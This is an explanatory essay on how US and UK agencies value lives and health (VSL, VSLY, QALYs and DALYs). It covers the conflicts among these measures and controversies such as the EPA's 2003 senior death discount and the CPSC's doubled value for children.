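# How regulators and health agencies have handled inconsistencies in their measures of welfare, and what this shows for AI governance

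## What are these measures, and in what sense are they inconsistent?

Regulators and health agencies use numerical measures of welfare to decide which risks to reduce and which treatments to pay for. An environmental agency considering a rule on soot needs a way to weigh the deaths it would prevent against the cost of filters. A health service with a fixed budget has to choose between a drug that adds months to the lives of cancer patients and one that lets people with arthritis walk without pain. The measures put such benefits on a common scale, in money or in years of healthy life, so that officials can add and compare them.

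In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a saved life at the wages the person would go on to earn. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that most people thought this too low, since nobody values their family mainly for its earning capacity. In 1981, President Reagan required American agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Administrations of both parties have kept the comparison a priority since, according to Robinson in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. The measures that replaced lost earnings are better, but some of their rankings conflict with each other or with principles that the same agencies profess, above all about age and disability. How institutions handled those conflicts matters for AI governance, because the same difficulty arises for any AI system whose builders give it a numerical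 objective that people dispute.

### The measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. The standard example comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

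VSL = payment per person ÷ cut in each person's risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate for small risks. The Department of Transportation assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $2,000 to remove a risk twice as large, but acknowledges that this no longer holds once the payment takes a substantial share of the person's income. The EPA notes that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Most of the evidence comes from economists' estimates of how much more employers have to pay for riskier jobs. EPA (2024) recommends a central figure of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates that range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million.

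The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is the same idea applied to one expected year of life gained. Analysts usually get it by division:

VSLY = VSL ÷ remaining life expectancy

Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, calculates the VSLY for a 40-year-old American woman, who can expect to live another 42.52 years. Dividing a VSL of $10 million by those years gives a VSLY of about $235,000. Many analysts discount the future, so that a distant year counts for less than a near one. At 3 percent a year, her 42.52 years become 23.09, and the VSLY rises to $433,000. The VSLY therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. New labour-market estimates by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), put it at $600,000 to $800,000 at 3 percent,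 and at more than double that at 10 percent. The division also assumes, as the EPA explains, that the VSL is the sum of the discounted values of the years ahead and that each of those years has the same value.

Health agencies mostly measure welfare in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY. This fraction, called the quality weight, is on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

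QALYs = years of life × quality weight

*How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025), from the UK Regulatory Policy Committee, gives an example in which two people each gain a year at a quality-of-life weight of 0.5, which makes one QALY in total. A treatment that doesn't extend life can also yield QALYs. If it raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, it yields 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health.

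The weights come from the public rather than from the person who has the condition. At the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, patients or their carers report the patient's state of health, and a representative sample of the population values that state. NICE (2025) describes a new set of values based on asking thousands of people how good or bad different health states would be.

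A cost-effectiveness threshold turns QALYs into decisions. It is the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY, and analysts compare it with a ratio:

cost per QALY = extra cost of the treatment ÷ extra QALYs it yields

A drug that costs £66,000 more than current care and yields 2 more QALYs costs £33,000 per QALY gained. NICE would normally have rejected it under its old range of £20,000 to £30,000, but not under the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that replaced it in 2026. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

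The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost health, so a health programme aims to avert DALYs but to gain QALYs. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease study, defines one DALY as one lost year of healthy life.

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

The disability weight runs the opposite way from the quality weight, so 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. A man who lives ten years with an illness weighted at 0.2, and then dies 30 years short of the standard life expectancy, accounts for 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

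### Two rules, two rankings

Suppose a regulator can issue one of two rules. Rule A prevents 100 deaths among people aged 80, who gain 8 years each. Rule B prevents 40 deaths among people aged 35, who gain 45 years each. The regulator uses a VSL of $10 million and a VSLY of $400,000 and, for simplicity, does not discount.

| | Rule A (age 80) | Rule B (age 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 40 |
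| Years gained per person | 8 | 45 |
| Total years gained | 800 | 1,800 |
| Value at $10 million per life | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| Value at $400,000 per life year | $320 million | $720 million |

If each rule costs $500 million, the VSL favours issuing A and dropping B, and the VSLY favours the reverse. Changing the dollar values of the VSL and VSLY would not remove the disagreement. Any constant VSL ranks the rules by deaths prevented, which puts A first, and any constant VSLY ranks them by years of life added, which puts B first.

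When VSLY is calculated as VSL ÷ remaining life expectancy, both can stay constant only if everyone has the same number of years left. If the regulator holds the VSLY at $400,000, the VSL is $3.2 million for the 80-year-olds and $18 million for the 35-year-olds. If it holds the VSL at $10 million, a year of life is worth $1.25 million at 80 and about $222,000 at 35. The regulator's two figures are consistent only for a person with exactly 25 years left to live.

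Hammitt proves the general version, which includes QALYs. At most one of the value per life, the value per life year and the value per QALY can be the same at every age, and Hammitt thinks it likely that none is. For example, at a constant VSL of $10 million, a cut of 5 in 100,000 in one year's risk of death is worth $500 to anyone. With a constant VSLY, set so that the two methods match at age 40, the same cut is worth about $955 to a newborn and $115 to an 80-year-old. If the risk falls by the same small amount in every later year too, the newborn's figure is 3.5 times the 40-year-old's, and the 80-year-old's is about a sixteenth of the 40-year-old's. Discounting narrows these gaps but doesn't close them.

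Hammitt shows that the three concepts are compatible, because they give identical answers if the value per life, per year or per QALY varies with age in the right way. The inconsistencies come from using constant values, which agencies do for decent reasons. There is little evidence on how the values change with age (the VSL probably rises and then falls, but nobody knows how steeply), and a single number is simpler, easier to explain and easier for the public to accept.

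More research would not remove this conflict, though. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, told the British government that using a constant value per life year alongside a constant value per prevented death leads to inconsistency across projects, however robust the two estimates are. An agency that measured both values perfectly could still rank rules A and B in opposite orders, depending on which value it used.

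### Three kinds of conflict

The two-rule case, in which two official measures conflict, could arise under real guidance. Hammitt reports that American guidance encourages agencies to use both the VSL and the VSLY. The British Treasury and the French prime minister's office publish reference values for each. Chilton and colleagues found that the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policy, recommended £60,000 for a year of life and also £60,000 for a QALY. On Hammitt's formulas, those two values can be equal only if people spend all their remaining years in full health.

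Two official bodies can also assign different monetary values to a QALY. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, when the British health department appraised raising the legal age for buying tobacco in 2024, it used the Green Book's newer figure of £70,000 per QALY and valued the health gains at £417 million. At £30,000 per QALY, then the top of NICE's normal range, the same gains would have been worth about £179 million.

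Part of that gap is defensible. The Green Book figure is meant to reflect what the public would pay for health, while NICE's threshold is meant to reflect what the NHS must give up elsewhere to pay for a new drug. A service with a fixed budget can sensibly refuse to pay £40,000 for a QALY that the public values at £70,000, if the money would buy more health elsewhere. But then the public would seem to want a bigger health budget than it has, and a minister who compares a smoking law with a cancer drug still finds a QALY valued differently in each case.

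A measure can also conflict with a principle that its users profess. Under NICE's manual, an additional QALY has the same weight whoever receives it, "except in specific circumstances"; NICE's older *The reference case* stated the rule without the exception. The rule treats patients equally in one sense, but it can give more weight to saving one patient than another. If a treatment keeps two patients alive for ten more years, one in full health and the other with a lasting impairment and a quality weight of 0.6, saving the first yields 10 QALYs and saving the second yields 6. An institution that ranks treatments this way and also promises not to discriminate needs to explain how the two are compatible, and the disability objection to the QALY starts from cases like this.

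The VSL looks safer here, since agencies apply one figure to everybody. The Department of Transportation forbids its analysts to adjust the number for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, and asks them to tell decision-makers who would benefit. The EPA notes an ethical concern that adjusting for age would imply support for protecting some people less from pollution than others. But a uniform VSL conflicts with another belief that is hard to give up, that 45 more years of life is a larger benefit than 8. Equal value per life and equal value per year are both natural readings of "treat people equally", but they lead to different assessments of rules A and B.

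Finally, a measure's theory can conflict with its use. The VSL is based on what people would pay, and richer people would pay more. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises for each 1 percent rise in income. Estimates that the Department of Transportation reviewed run from about 0.5 to about 1. If the average VSL is $10 million and the elasticity is 1, a person with half the average income has a VSL of $5 million. At an elasticity of 0.55, which the department has used, that person's VSL is about $6.8 million. The EPA says that the ideal VSL would come from the preferences of the population a policy affects. Applying this literally would make clean air worth less in a poor town than in a rich one, but both agencies use a single number regardless of income.

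The EPA's scientific advisers supported raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) as incomes grow over time, but opposed adjusting it for differences in income between people today. Yet the evidence that the VSL rises with income is cross-sectional, as the EPA notes, meaning that it comes from comparing richer and poorer people at one time. The agency accepts those comparisons as a reason to value preventing a death in 2040 more highly than preventing one now, but not as a reason to value preventing a rich person's death more highly than a poor person's. That may well be the right policy, but it does not follow from willingness to pay.

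NICE's threshold has moved away from its theoretical basis in much the same way. Under NICE's own methods, the highest acceptable cost per QALY should be the value of the care that a new drug displaces. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, put that at about £13,000 per QALY, well under any range NICE has used. If they are right, a drug that NICE accepts at £35,000 per QALY displaces care that would have given other patients about 2.7 QALYs for each one the drug provides. Their article is an editorial against the latest increase, but the studies behind the £13,000 figure used several methods and datasets, and all produced estimates well below £20,000. NICE responds that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend on health. That is a reasonable view of who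 should set the threshold, but it doesn't make the threshold an estimate of the value of displaced care.

### Inconsistent, or merely unpopular?

Some economists would not call most of these results inconsistencies. A ranking by total QALYs is internally consistent, so if treatment X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. It favours people who stand to gain more healthy years because its designers intended it to. Someone who dislikes that implication may want a different measure, but has not found an error in this one.

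On this view, attempts to fix an inconsistency often introduce one. Kip Viscusi objects that a special premium for children's lives would be inconsistent with the VSL that people's choices reveal over a lifetime, and calls the various discounts for older people arbitrary. He would use the VSLY to value small changes in life expectancy. Limiting the VSLY to small changes would often keep the two measures from conflicting, but someone would still have to decide whether the 8 years in rule A count as small.

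The reply is strong against critics who simply reject a measure's values. It is weaker when an institution has committed to both sides. An agency that promises everyone equal protection and then ranks its rules by life years has made two commitments that cannot both determine the same decision. The reply does not apply to the arithmetic conflict between the two constants, which Hammitt, Chilton and Jones-Lee, who are also economists, treat as simply a matter of consistency.

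Another objection is to the VSL itself. The lecture *How to value a person's life* argues that economists stopped pricing deaths and began to price risks of death to rescue a method that was giving absurd answers. Suppose each of the 100,000 people would instead accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death in return for $100. A project that imposes this risk then passes if it brings in more than $10 million. But if everyone knows in advance who will die, that person would probably accept no sum of money, and the project fails, although it causes the same single death. The lecture concludes that adding up what people would pay or accept is inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and that economists should have abandoned the practice long ago. Few regulators have abandoned it. A defender of the VSL can answer that regulators almost never know who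 will die, so this case seldom arises. That defends the VSL as a practical tool but does not answer the theoretical objection.

Institutions that ran into these conflicts have mostly kept the measure and found ways to adjust or overrule it. One is a discretionary override, which lets authorised people depart from the measure's recommendation in a particular case. NICE's committees may do this on grounds of equity, although a study summarised by the health economics institute OHE found them extremely reluctant to do so explicitly. Another is an equity weight, a multiplier that makes benefits to some group count for more, such as the extra weight on QALYs for the severely ill that the NICE Decision Support Unit (2024) describes. The bluntest is a political veto, in which an outside authority such as a minister, legislature or court bars the measure or cancels its result. According to a Federalist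 Society article, this happened when the White House's regulatory office advised the EPA to drop the age discount in its 2003 analysis of air pollution.

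## Why have US agencies put different dollar values on a life?

Agencies that all count deaths prevented, rather than years of life saved, can still disagree about the same rule because they put different dollar values on each prevented death. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life*, a 1988 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, found substantial evidence that agencies' values differed widely. They still differed at the start of 2008, when the Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $3 million, less than half of the EPA's figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. That February the department raised its value to $5.8 million and called the old one "seriously out of date".

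### Where the estimates come from

Most estimates come from wages. An economist takes data on a large number of workers, matches each of them to the death rate in their line of work, and fits an equation such as this one:

annual wage = a + b × (annual risk of death at work) + effects of education, union membership, location and so on

The coefficient b is the VSL. If b is $10 million, a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar job.

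The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "otherwise similar". Dangerous industries may pay well for reasons unrelated to danger, such as strong unions, and an economist who doesn't account for those reasons will attribute the extra pay to the risk. The estimate also depends on the source of the death rates. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, describes a review by the economists Janusz Mrozek and Laura Taylor that put the VSL at $3.7 million with risk data from one federal agency and $6.5 million with data from another, in 2019 dollars. Workers are also an unrepresentative sample for a pollution rule, since the people killed by dirty air tend to be older and sicker.

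Some economists study consumers' choices instead. People spend money on bicycle helmets and time on buckling seat belts, and both choices imply a value for safety. But researchers have to guess what the time and discomfort are worth. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) cites a study in which the VSL implied by seat belt use ranged from $3.8 million to $17.2 million, depending on that guess.

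The remaining method is to survey people. In a contingent valuation survey, people say what they would pay for one specified cut in risk. In a choice experiment, they pick between several options that differ in risk and cost, and the analyst uses their choices to work out how much they would pay for a given cut in risk. Surveys can cover retired people, and risks such as cancer that are hard to value from wage data. Their weakness is that nobody has to pay, and people don't always do what they say they would.

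Pooling the studies does not produce a single agreed value, because economists pool them in different ways. Banzhaf found average VSLs from $4.3 million to $13.8 million across the published reviews. Part of the difference comes from technical choices. One review, for instance, dropped estimates below zero. A noisy method will sometimes give a negative estimate by chance, even though nobody thinks the true VSL is negative, just as it will sometimes give an absurdly high one. Dropping only the low errors raises the average. Banzhaf combined the reviews and got a central value of $8.0 million, with a 90 percent interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million.

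### The current figures

The EPA's $10.7 million figure is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, which are listed in its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024). Two of them come from a single 1991 paper: $1.34 million for American workers, the lowest on the list, and $17.02 million for Japanese workers. Both go into the American average with equal weight. In 2016 the agency tried to replace the list with 18 newer studies, but its Science Advisory Board asked for substantial revisions and the agency never adopted the update. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, concluded that the recent research is rich enough to support a new figure.

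The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026).

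| Agency | VSL | Dollar year | Evidence | Growth in incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates, 1974–1991 | Added separately |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | 9 wage studies, 1997–2003 | Included |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million | 2025 | 6 wage studies and 3 surveys, 2001–2013 | Included |

Most of the gap between the EPA's figure and those of the other two agencies comes from accounting differences. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, so about half of the $3.5 million difference comes from comparing different years. The rest comes from when the agencies account for income growth. The other two include it in their headline figures, while the EPA adjusts its headline figure only for inflation and adds income growth later, when it analyses a rule. According to Banzhaf, the EPA's VSL in 2019 dollars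 was $9.4 million before that step and $11.2 million after it. Raising the EPA's $10.7 million in the same proportion gives about $12.7 million, slightly above the Department of Transportation's value for the same year.

The three agencies now roughly agree, which is a big change from 2008, but this agreement doesn't mean much because they use different studies and adjust for income differently. The EPA uses an income elasticity of 0.4 and measures income by GDP per person. The other two use an elasticity of 1 and median earnings, which have grown much more slowly. The EPA's lower elasticity happens to offset its faster-growing measure of income.

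HHS also uses its VSL and the life expectancy of a 40-year-old to derive a value per life year ($611,000 at a 3 percent discount rate) and a value per QALY ($726,000). The three constants are consistent with one another at that age but, as Hammitt's proof implies, not at others.

### The air office's lower figure

In 2004 the EPA's air office, which writes the agency's rules on air pollution, stopped using the agency's standard VSL and based its own on two newer reviews of the wage studies. It took the 25th percentile of the estimates in Mrozek and Taylor's review, about $1 million, and the 75th percentile in a review by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, about $10 million. The office used the midpoint, $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, as its VSL.

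The public found out about the reductions in July 2008, when the Associated Press compared more than a dozen years of EPA analyses. CBS News carried the results in *Life Not Worth As Much, Says Gov't Agency*. The switch in 2004 had cut the value by 8 percent. Then in May 2008, in a rule on pollution from trains and boats, the EPA left out a year's adjustment for inflation. Together the two changes lowered the VSL by 11 percent, from about $7.8 million to $6.9 million. (*Cosmic Markdown* (Fahrenthold, 2008), in the Washington Post, gives figures that imply a 10 percent fall.) The EPA's water office never adopted the change and used $8.7 million in 2006, so for several years the EPA officially placed a higher value on preventing a death from water pollution than on preventing one from air pollution.

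When a rule's costs and benefits are close, a cut of this size can change which is larger. The Associated Press gave the example of a hypothetical rule that costs $18 billion and prevents 2,500 deaths. Its benefits are $19.5 billion if the agency values each life at $7.8 million, but $17.25 billion, less than the cost, if it uses $6.9 million.

Critics accused the Bush administration of lowering the number to avoid regulating. EPA officials denied it and said they had followed better studies. A third review, published in 2006, gave some support to the number itself, with an average of $5.4 million. The method is much harder to defend. Averaging the low end of one review with the high end of another has no statistical rationale, and Viscusi, whose work supplied the high end, said so. Granger Morgan, who chaired the agency's Science Advisory Board, called this kind of calculation "basically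 numerology". The air office had never sent its figure for peer review, and no study explains why the figure left out a year of inflation.

In September 2008 a Senate committee approved a bill from Barbara Boxer, a Democrat, that would have barred the EPA from using a VSL below its previous highest one, and from lowering the value because of age, income, race, illness or disability. The full Senate never voted on it. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Restoring the Value of Every American in Environmental Decisions Act* (2008) includes a dissent by the Republican James Inhofe, who complained that the committee had held no hearing and was inserting its own moral preferences into an economic exercise. If better research had pointed to a lower value, the bill would have required the EPA to ignore it.

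The EPA itself reversed the cut. It returned to the value in its 2000 guidelines for all its rules until a new one could pass peer review, which has not yet happened. Other agencies raised their values. The ABA Journal's *US Agencies Raise Value of Life by Millions of Dollars* reports that by 2010 the Food and Drug Administration had gone from $5 million to $7.9 million, and the EPA was using $9.1 million in proposed limits on air pollution. These increases made tougher rules easier to justify, which suited the administration, much as the earlier cut had suited its predecessor. But they also brought the values closer to the evidence. Several experts told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that the increases were long overdue because some agencies hadn't adjusted for inflation in more than a decade.

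### Should some deaths count for more?

A VSL based on willingness to pay need not be the same for every kind of death. People dread some deaths more than others, and if they would pay more to avoid the ones they dread, the theory implies a higher VSL for those deaths. Officials have taken up this idea at least three times.

In 2010, the EPA considered valuing a prevented cancer death 50 percent above other prevented deaths, as The National Interest's *Disregarding the Value of Life* recounts. In a paper that year, the EPA said there was enough evidence for some premium, citing the long illness and dread that come with cancer, and asked its Science Advisory Board for advice. The EPA also proposed in the paper to rename the "value of a statistical life" (VSL), because the phrase reminded people of a mugger's "your money or your life", and to state the value per one-in-a-million reduction in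 the risk of death. A VSL of $10 million would then be stated as $10. The board finished its review in 2011, but the EPA's 2024 guidance has neither the premium nor the new name.

That guidance supports adjusting for the timing of a risk but says that the evidence is too limited for most other adjustments. It also warns analysts to be careful about correcting for some factors and not others. For example, many cancers appear decades after the exposure that caused them, and the EPA discounts delayed benefits. If an agency starts with a VSL of $10 million, adds 50 percent for cancer, and discounts for a 20-year delay at 3 percent a year, the result is about $8.3 million, less than the value of preventing an accidental death today. An agency that added the premium but ignored the delay would use $15 million, which is further from the fully adjusted value than the original $10 million.

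For terrorism, a 2008 report for the customs agency recommended a VSL of $6.3 million and suggested a second calculation at $12.6 million. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) justifies the higher value on the grounds that people see terrorism as more dreaded, more ambiguous and less under their control than accidents at work. Homeland security officials rarely know how many attacks a rule will stop, so they often calculate how many deaths it would have to prevent to cover its cost. A rule costing $126 million would have to prevent 20 deaths at the lower value and 10 at the higher. The Coast Guard drew on the customs report later in 2008 and used $6.3 million.

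The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, doubled the value of a statistical life for children when it analysed a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle them. In 2023 it proposed doing this in its analyses generally, using $11.6 million for an adult and $23.2 million for a child. It relied mainly on surveys in which parents said they would pay more to protect their children than themselves.

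Kniesner and Viscusi reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. One survey about skin cancer found that parents valued their children's safety twice as highly as their own, but data on car purchases showed about the same value for both. In a French survey, parents valued risks to a child at 2.6 times risks to themselves and risks to other adults in the household at 2.5 times, which looks more like ordinary unselfishness than a premium for youth. If agencies doubled the value for children, the value placed on a person's life would also fall by three quarters on their eighteenth birthday, because the VSL estimated from wage data is about $6.1 million at that age.

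Doubling the VSL wasn't enough to justify the rule on cords, whose benefits would have exceeded its costs only if the commission had tripled it. The commission issued the rule anyway, and a federal appeals court threw it out in 2023, partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the analysis. The final guidance, in April 2024, kept the doubled value only for side calculations that test how much a result depends on its assumptions. In February 2026 the commission withdrew the guidance. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists as reasons the thin evidence (four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando), the cliff, the risk of losing in court, and the appearance of inflating benefits to get a desired result. The commission also had a political reason, because an executive order had brought independent agencies under the White House's guidance on analysis.

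The commission added that it could still give children priority as a matter of policy, without hiding that choice in the VSL. This distinction is sensible because officials who want to protect children at a higher cost per death prevented can say so and defend it, and readers can still see what the rule costs. But by making it, the commission concedes that the single number leaves out something it cares about.

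### One value for rich and poor

Income is the hardest case because there is good evidence that the VSL varies with it, and agencies deliberately ignore that evidence. Robinson and colleagues report that agencies see a single value as promoting equal treatment and equal protection. A lower VSL in poor districts would give people there less protection because they had less money. Kniesner and Viscusi, who have spent much of their careers measuring how the VSL varies, also favour one value in most contexts, so that the government trades money against risk at the same rate for everyone.

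Economists object that this can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose a drinking water rule cuts each customer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and adds $80 to each water bill. At a VSL of $10 million, the cut in risk is worth $100, so the rule passes. But in a poor town where people's own VSL is $5 million, it is worth only $50 to each of them. The government has made them pay $80 for $50 of safety, when they might have preferred to spend the money on food or a doctor. Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004), five years before he took charge of the White House office that reviews regulations.

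The objection holds only if the people who get the benefit also pay for it. If the shareholders of a distant power company pay, residents of the poor town get $50 of safety for free, and a lower VSL might mean they don't get the rule at all. Water rules often look like the first case and air rules like the second, so a regulator who took the objection seriously would need to work out who pays for each rule, which is often hard. A uniform VSL is crude, but it spares agencies from having to do this and from having to announce that a poor person's death matters less.

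### The cost of a year of life in practice

Even a uniform VSL would not make the government spend the same amount to save each life, because most environmental laws don't require officials to weigh costs against benefits, and some forbid it. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) is the best-known attempt to measure the resulting differences in spending. It collected published economic analyses of 587 US measures, including vaccinations, seat belts and emission limits, and converted the results into a cost per year of life saved, in 1993 dollars.

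Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The median for toxin control was more than a hundred times the median for medical care. The official values for a life, which were the subject of the disputes over the VSL, differed much less, by a factor of two or three.

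Tengs and John Graham followed this up in 1996 with a smaller set of 185 measures whose national costs and effects they could estimate. Each year the country was spending about $21.4 billion on these measures and preventing about 56,700 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures in the set could have prevented about 60,200 more.

Opponents of regulation began quoting the 60,000 as the death toll of wasteful environmental rules. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman, in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (2002), pointed out that most of the environmental measures in the follow-up had never taken effect. Scrapping a rule that nobody adopted frees no money for vaccines. The original list has the same problem. It mixes measures the government adopted with ones it only studied, and some of the most expensive entries may be measures that officials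 rejected because of their cost. Cost per life year also leaves out the illness a pollution rule prevents and the rivers it cleans. These objections undermine the claim that environmental regulation was using up the money for cheap ways of saving lives, but not the finding that such ways were going unused.

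## What happened when the EPA counted older people's lives for less?

Agencies have kept the same value per life for rich and poor, but in 2002 the EPA tried a lower one for older people in its analysis of Clear Skies, President Bush's bill to limit emissions from power plants. Fine soot kills mostly older people, so a lower value for them was bound to greatly reduce the estimated benefits. The EPA expected the bill to prevent 7,900 deaths in 2010, about 6,000 of them among people aged 65 or over.

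The EPA presented two analyses of the bill's benefits. The base analysis valued every prevented death at $6.1 million, regardless of age, and put total benefits at $93 billion. The alternative analysis used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70, and put total benefits at $11 billion, about twice the bill's cost. Opponents called the 37 percent gap between the values for the two age groups the "senior death discount".

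### What made the benefits fall

The discount cannot explain most of that fall. Even if the EPA had cut every benefit in the base analysis by 37 percent, regardless of age, about $59 billion would have remained.

Aldy and Viscusi's *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life* lists the numbers of deaths used in the two analyses by age, which makes it possible to separate the changes. The table below introduces the changes one at a time. It covers only deaths prevented in 2010 and treats everyone aged 65 or over as if they were over 70.

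| Change | Deaths prevented | Value per death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base analysis | 7,900 | $6.1 million | $48.2 billion |
| Count deaths from short-term exposure only | 4,700 | $6.1 million | $28.7 billion |
| Lower the VSL for everyone | 4,700 | $3.7 million | $17.4 billion |
| Apply the 37 percent discount | 4,700 | $3.7 million or $2.3 million | $12.4 billion |

The largest drop comes from counting fewer deaths. Studies of short-term exposure look for extra deaths in the days after pollution rises. Studies of long-term exposure compare people who have breathed cleaner or dirtier air for years, and they find more deaths. The next drop comes from the lower VSL, which cut the value of a life by 39 percent, even for younger adults. The discount for older people brought the total cut for those over 70 to 62 percent.

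The discount removes only $5 billion in the table because it is applied last, after the other two changes have shrunk the total. If it were applied first, it would remove about $14 billion, or 28 percent of the value of the deaths prevented, according to Aldy and Viscusi. The Congressional Research Service also puts its effect at more than $13 billion. In either order, the other two changes account for most of the fall.

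The value of prevented deaths falls by 74 percent in the table, which doesn't fully account for the 88 percent fall in the EPA's total. The EPA also tried valuing deaths by the years of life lost, which probably explains some of the difference.

### The hearings and the withdrawal

The 37 percent came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee, who later worked with Chilton on the study for the British government. The EPA had used the same two values, $3.7 million and $2.3 million, in a rule on snowmobile pollution. The Center for Effective Government's *Administration Devalues the Elderly* (2003) blames John Graham, who had demanded a more "refined" analysis of that rule. Graham, who had worked with Tengs on the cost of saving lives, was by then running the office that reviews regulations within the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

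In the spring of 2003 the EPA toured the country to ask older Americans how it could better protect them from pollution, but the sessions turned into protests. Some demonstrators at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 29 April wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. One activist told the newspaper that seniors' votes would not be discounted.

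At the last session, in Baltimore on 7 May, EPA head Christie Whitman announced that the agency had dropped the discount. O'Brien (2003) reported in *EPA to Stop Analysis Devaluing Worth of Elderly* that Whitman explained the method had come straight from OMB and that the EPA's scientific experts had never reviewed it.

The next day's New York Times reported that Graham still considered the overall approach valid and expected it to keep influencing decisions at the EPA and elsewhere. Whitman conceded that his method would continue to accompany the agency's studies, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Bush Policy Places Lesser Value on Lives of Elderly*. On 20 May Senator Joe Lieberman wrote to ask Graham whether he or Whitman spoke for the administration. In the letter, which appears in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), Lieberman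 also asked why OMB had encouraged a method that Graham now admitted had technical problems.

Graham told critics that the Clinton administration had used such a factor first, in its 2000 limits on diesel engines. He also argued that some of the same analyses valued each remaining year of life more highly for older people than for younger people. He told the Los Angeles Times that recent rules had used $273,000 for each year of life for people over 65 and $172,000 for those under 65.

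This was true, but it was a weak defence. With a discount rate r and L years of life left, the value per year is:

VSLY = r × VSL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

At a discount rate of 3 percent, $3.7 million spread over 35 years comes to about $172,000 a year. In the snowmobile rule, the EPA assumed that people over 65 had ten years left, and spreading the same sum over ten years gives $434,000 a year. Reducing that by 37 percent gives $273,000. So Graham's higher value per year already included the senior discount, and ten years at that value, discounted at 3 percent, add up to the same $2.3 million that the protesters objected to.

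### Graham's memo and the ban in Congress

On 30 May Graham sent agencies a memo that dropped the discount. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) quotes its instruction that the VSL should "be the same for people of all ages". Graham also recommended that agencies present results using both the VSL and the VSLY, with a larger VSLY for senior citizens. He mentioned the figure of $434,000 per year for people over 65, this time without the discount, but did not recommend it, because he thought the subject needed more research.

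In September 2003, OMB put much the same advice into Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. It told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age, to consider showing both the VSL and the VSLY, and to use a larger VSLY for senior citizens. It did not specify how much larger or who counted as a senior citizen.

These omissions left the main question open, as an example from the Congressional Research Service shows. Suppose an agency uses $400,000 a year for people over 65, who have 15 years left, and $200,000 a year for younger people, who have 40. An older person's life is then valued at $6 million and a younger person's at $8 million, even though each of the older person's years counts for twice as much. To make the lives equal, the agency would have to raise the older group's figure to about $533,000 a year. The VSLY analysis would then give the same answer as the VSL, so there would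 be no reason to do it. The Center for Effective Government raised this sound objection at the time. A smaller increase would leave a senior discount in place, though a less visible one.

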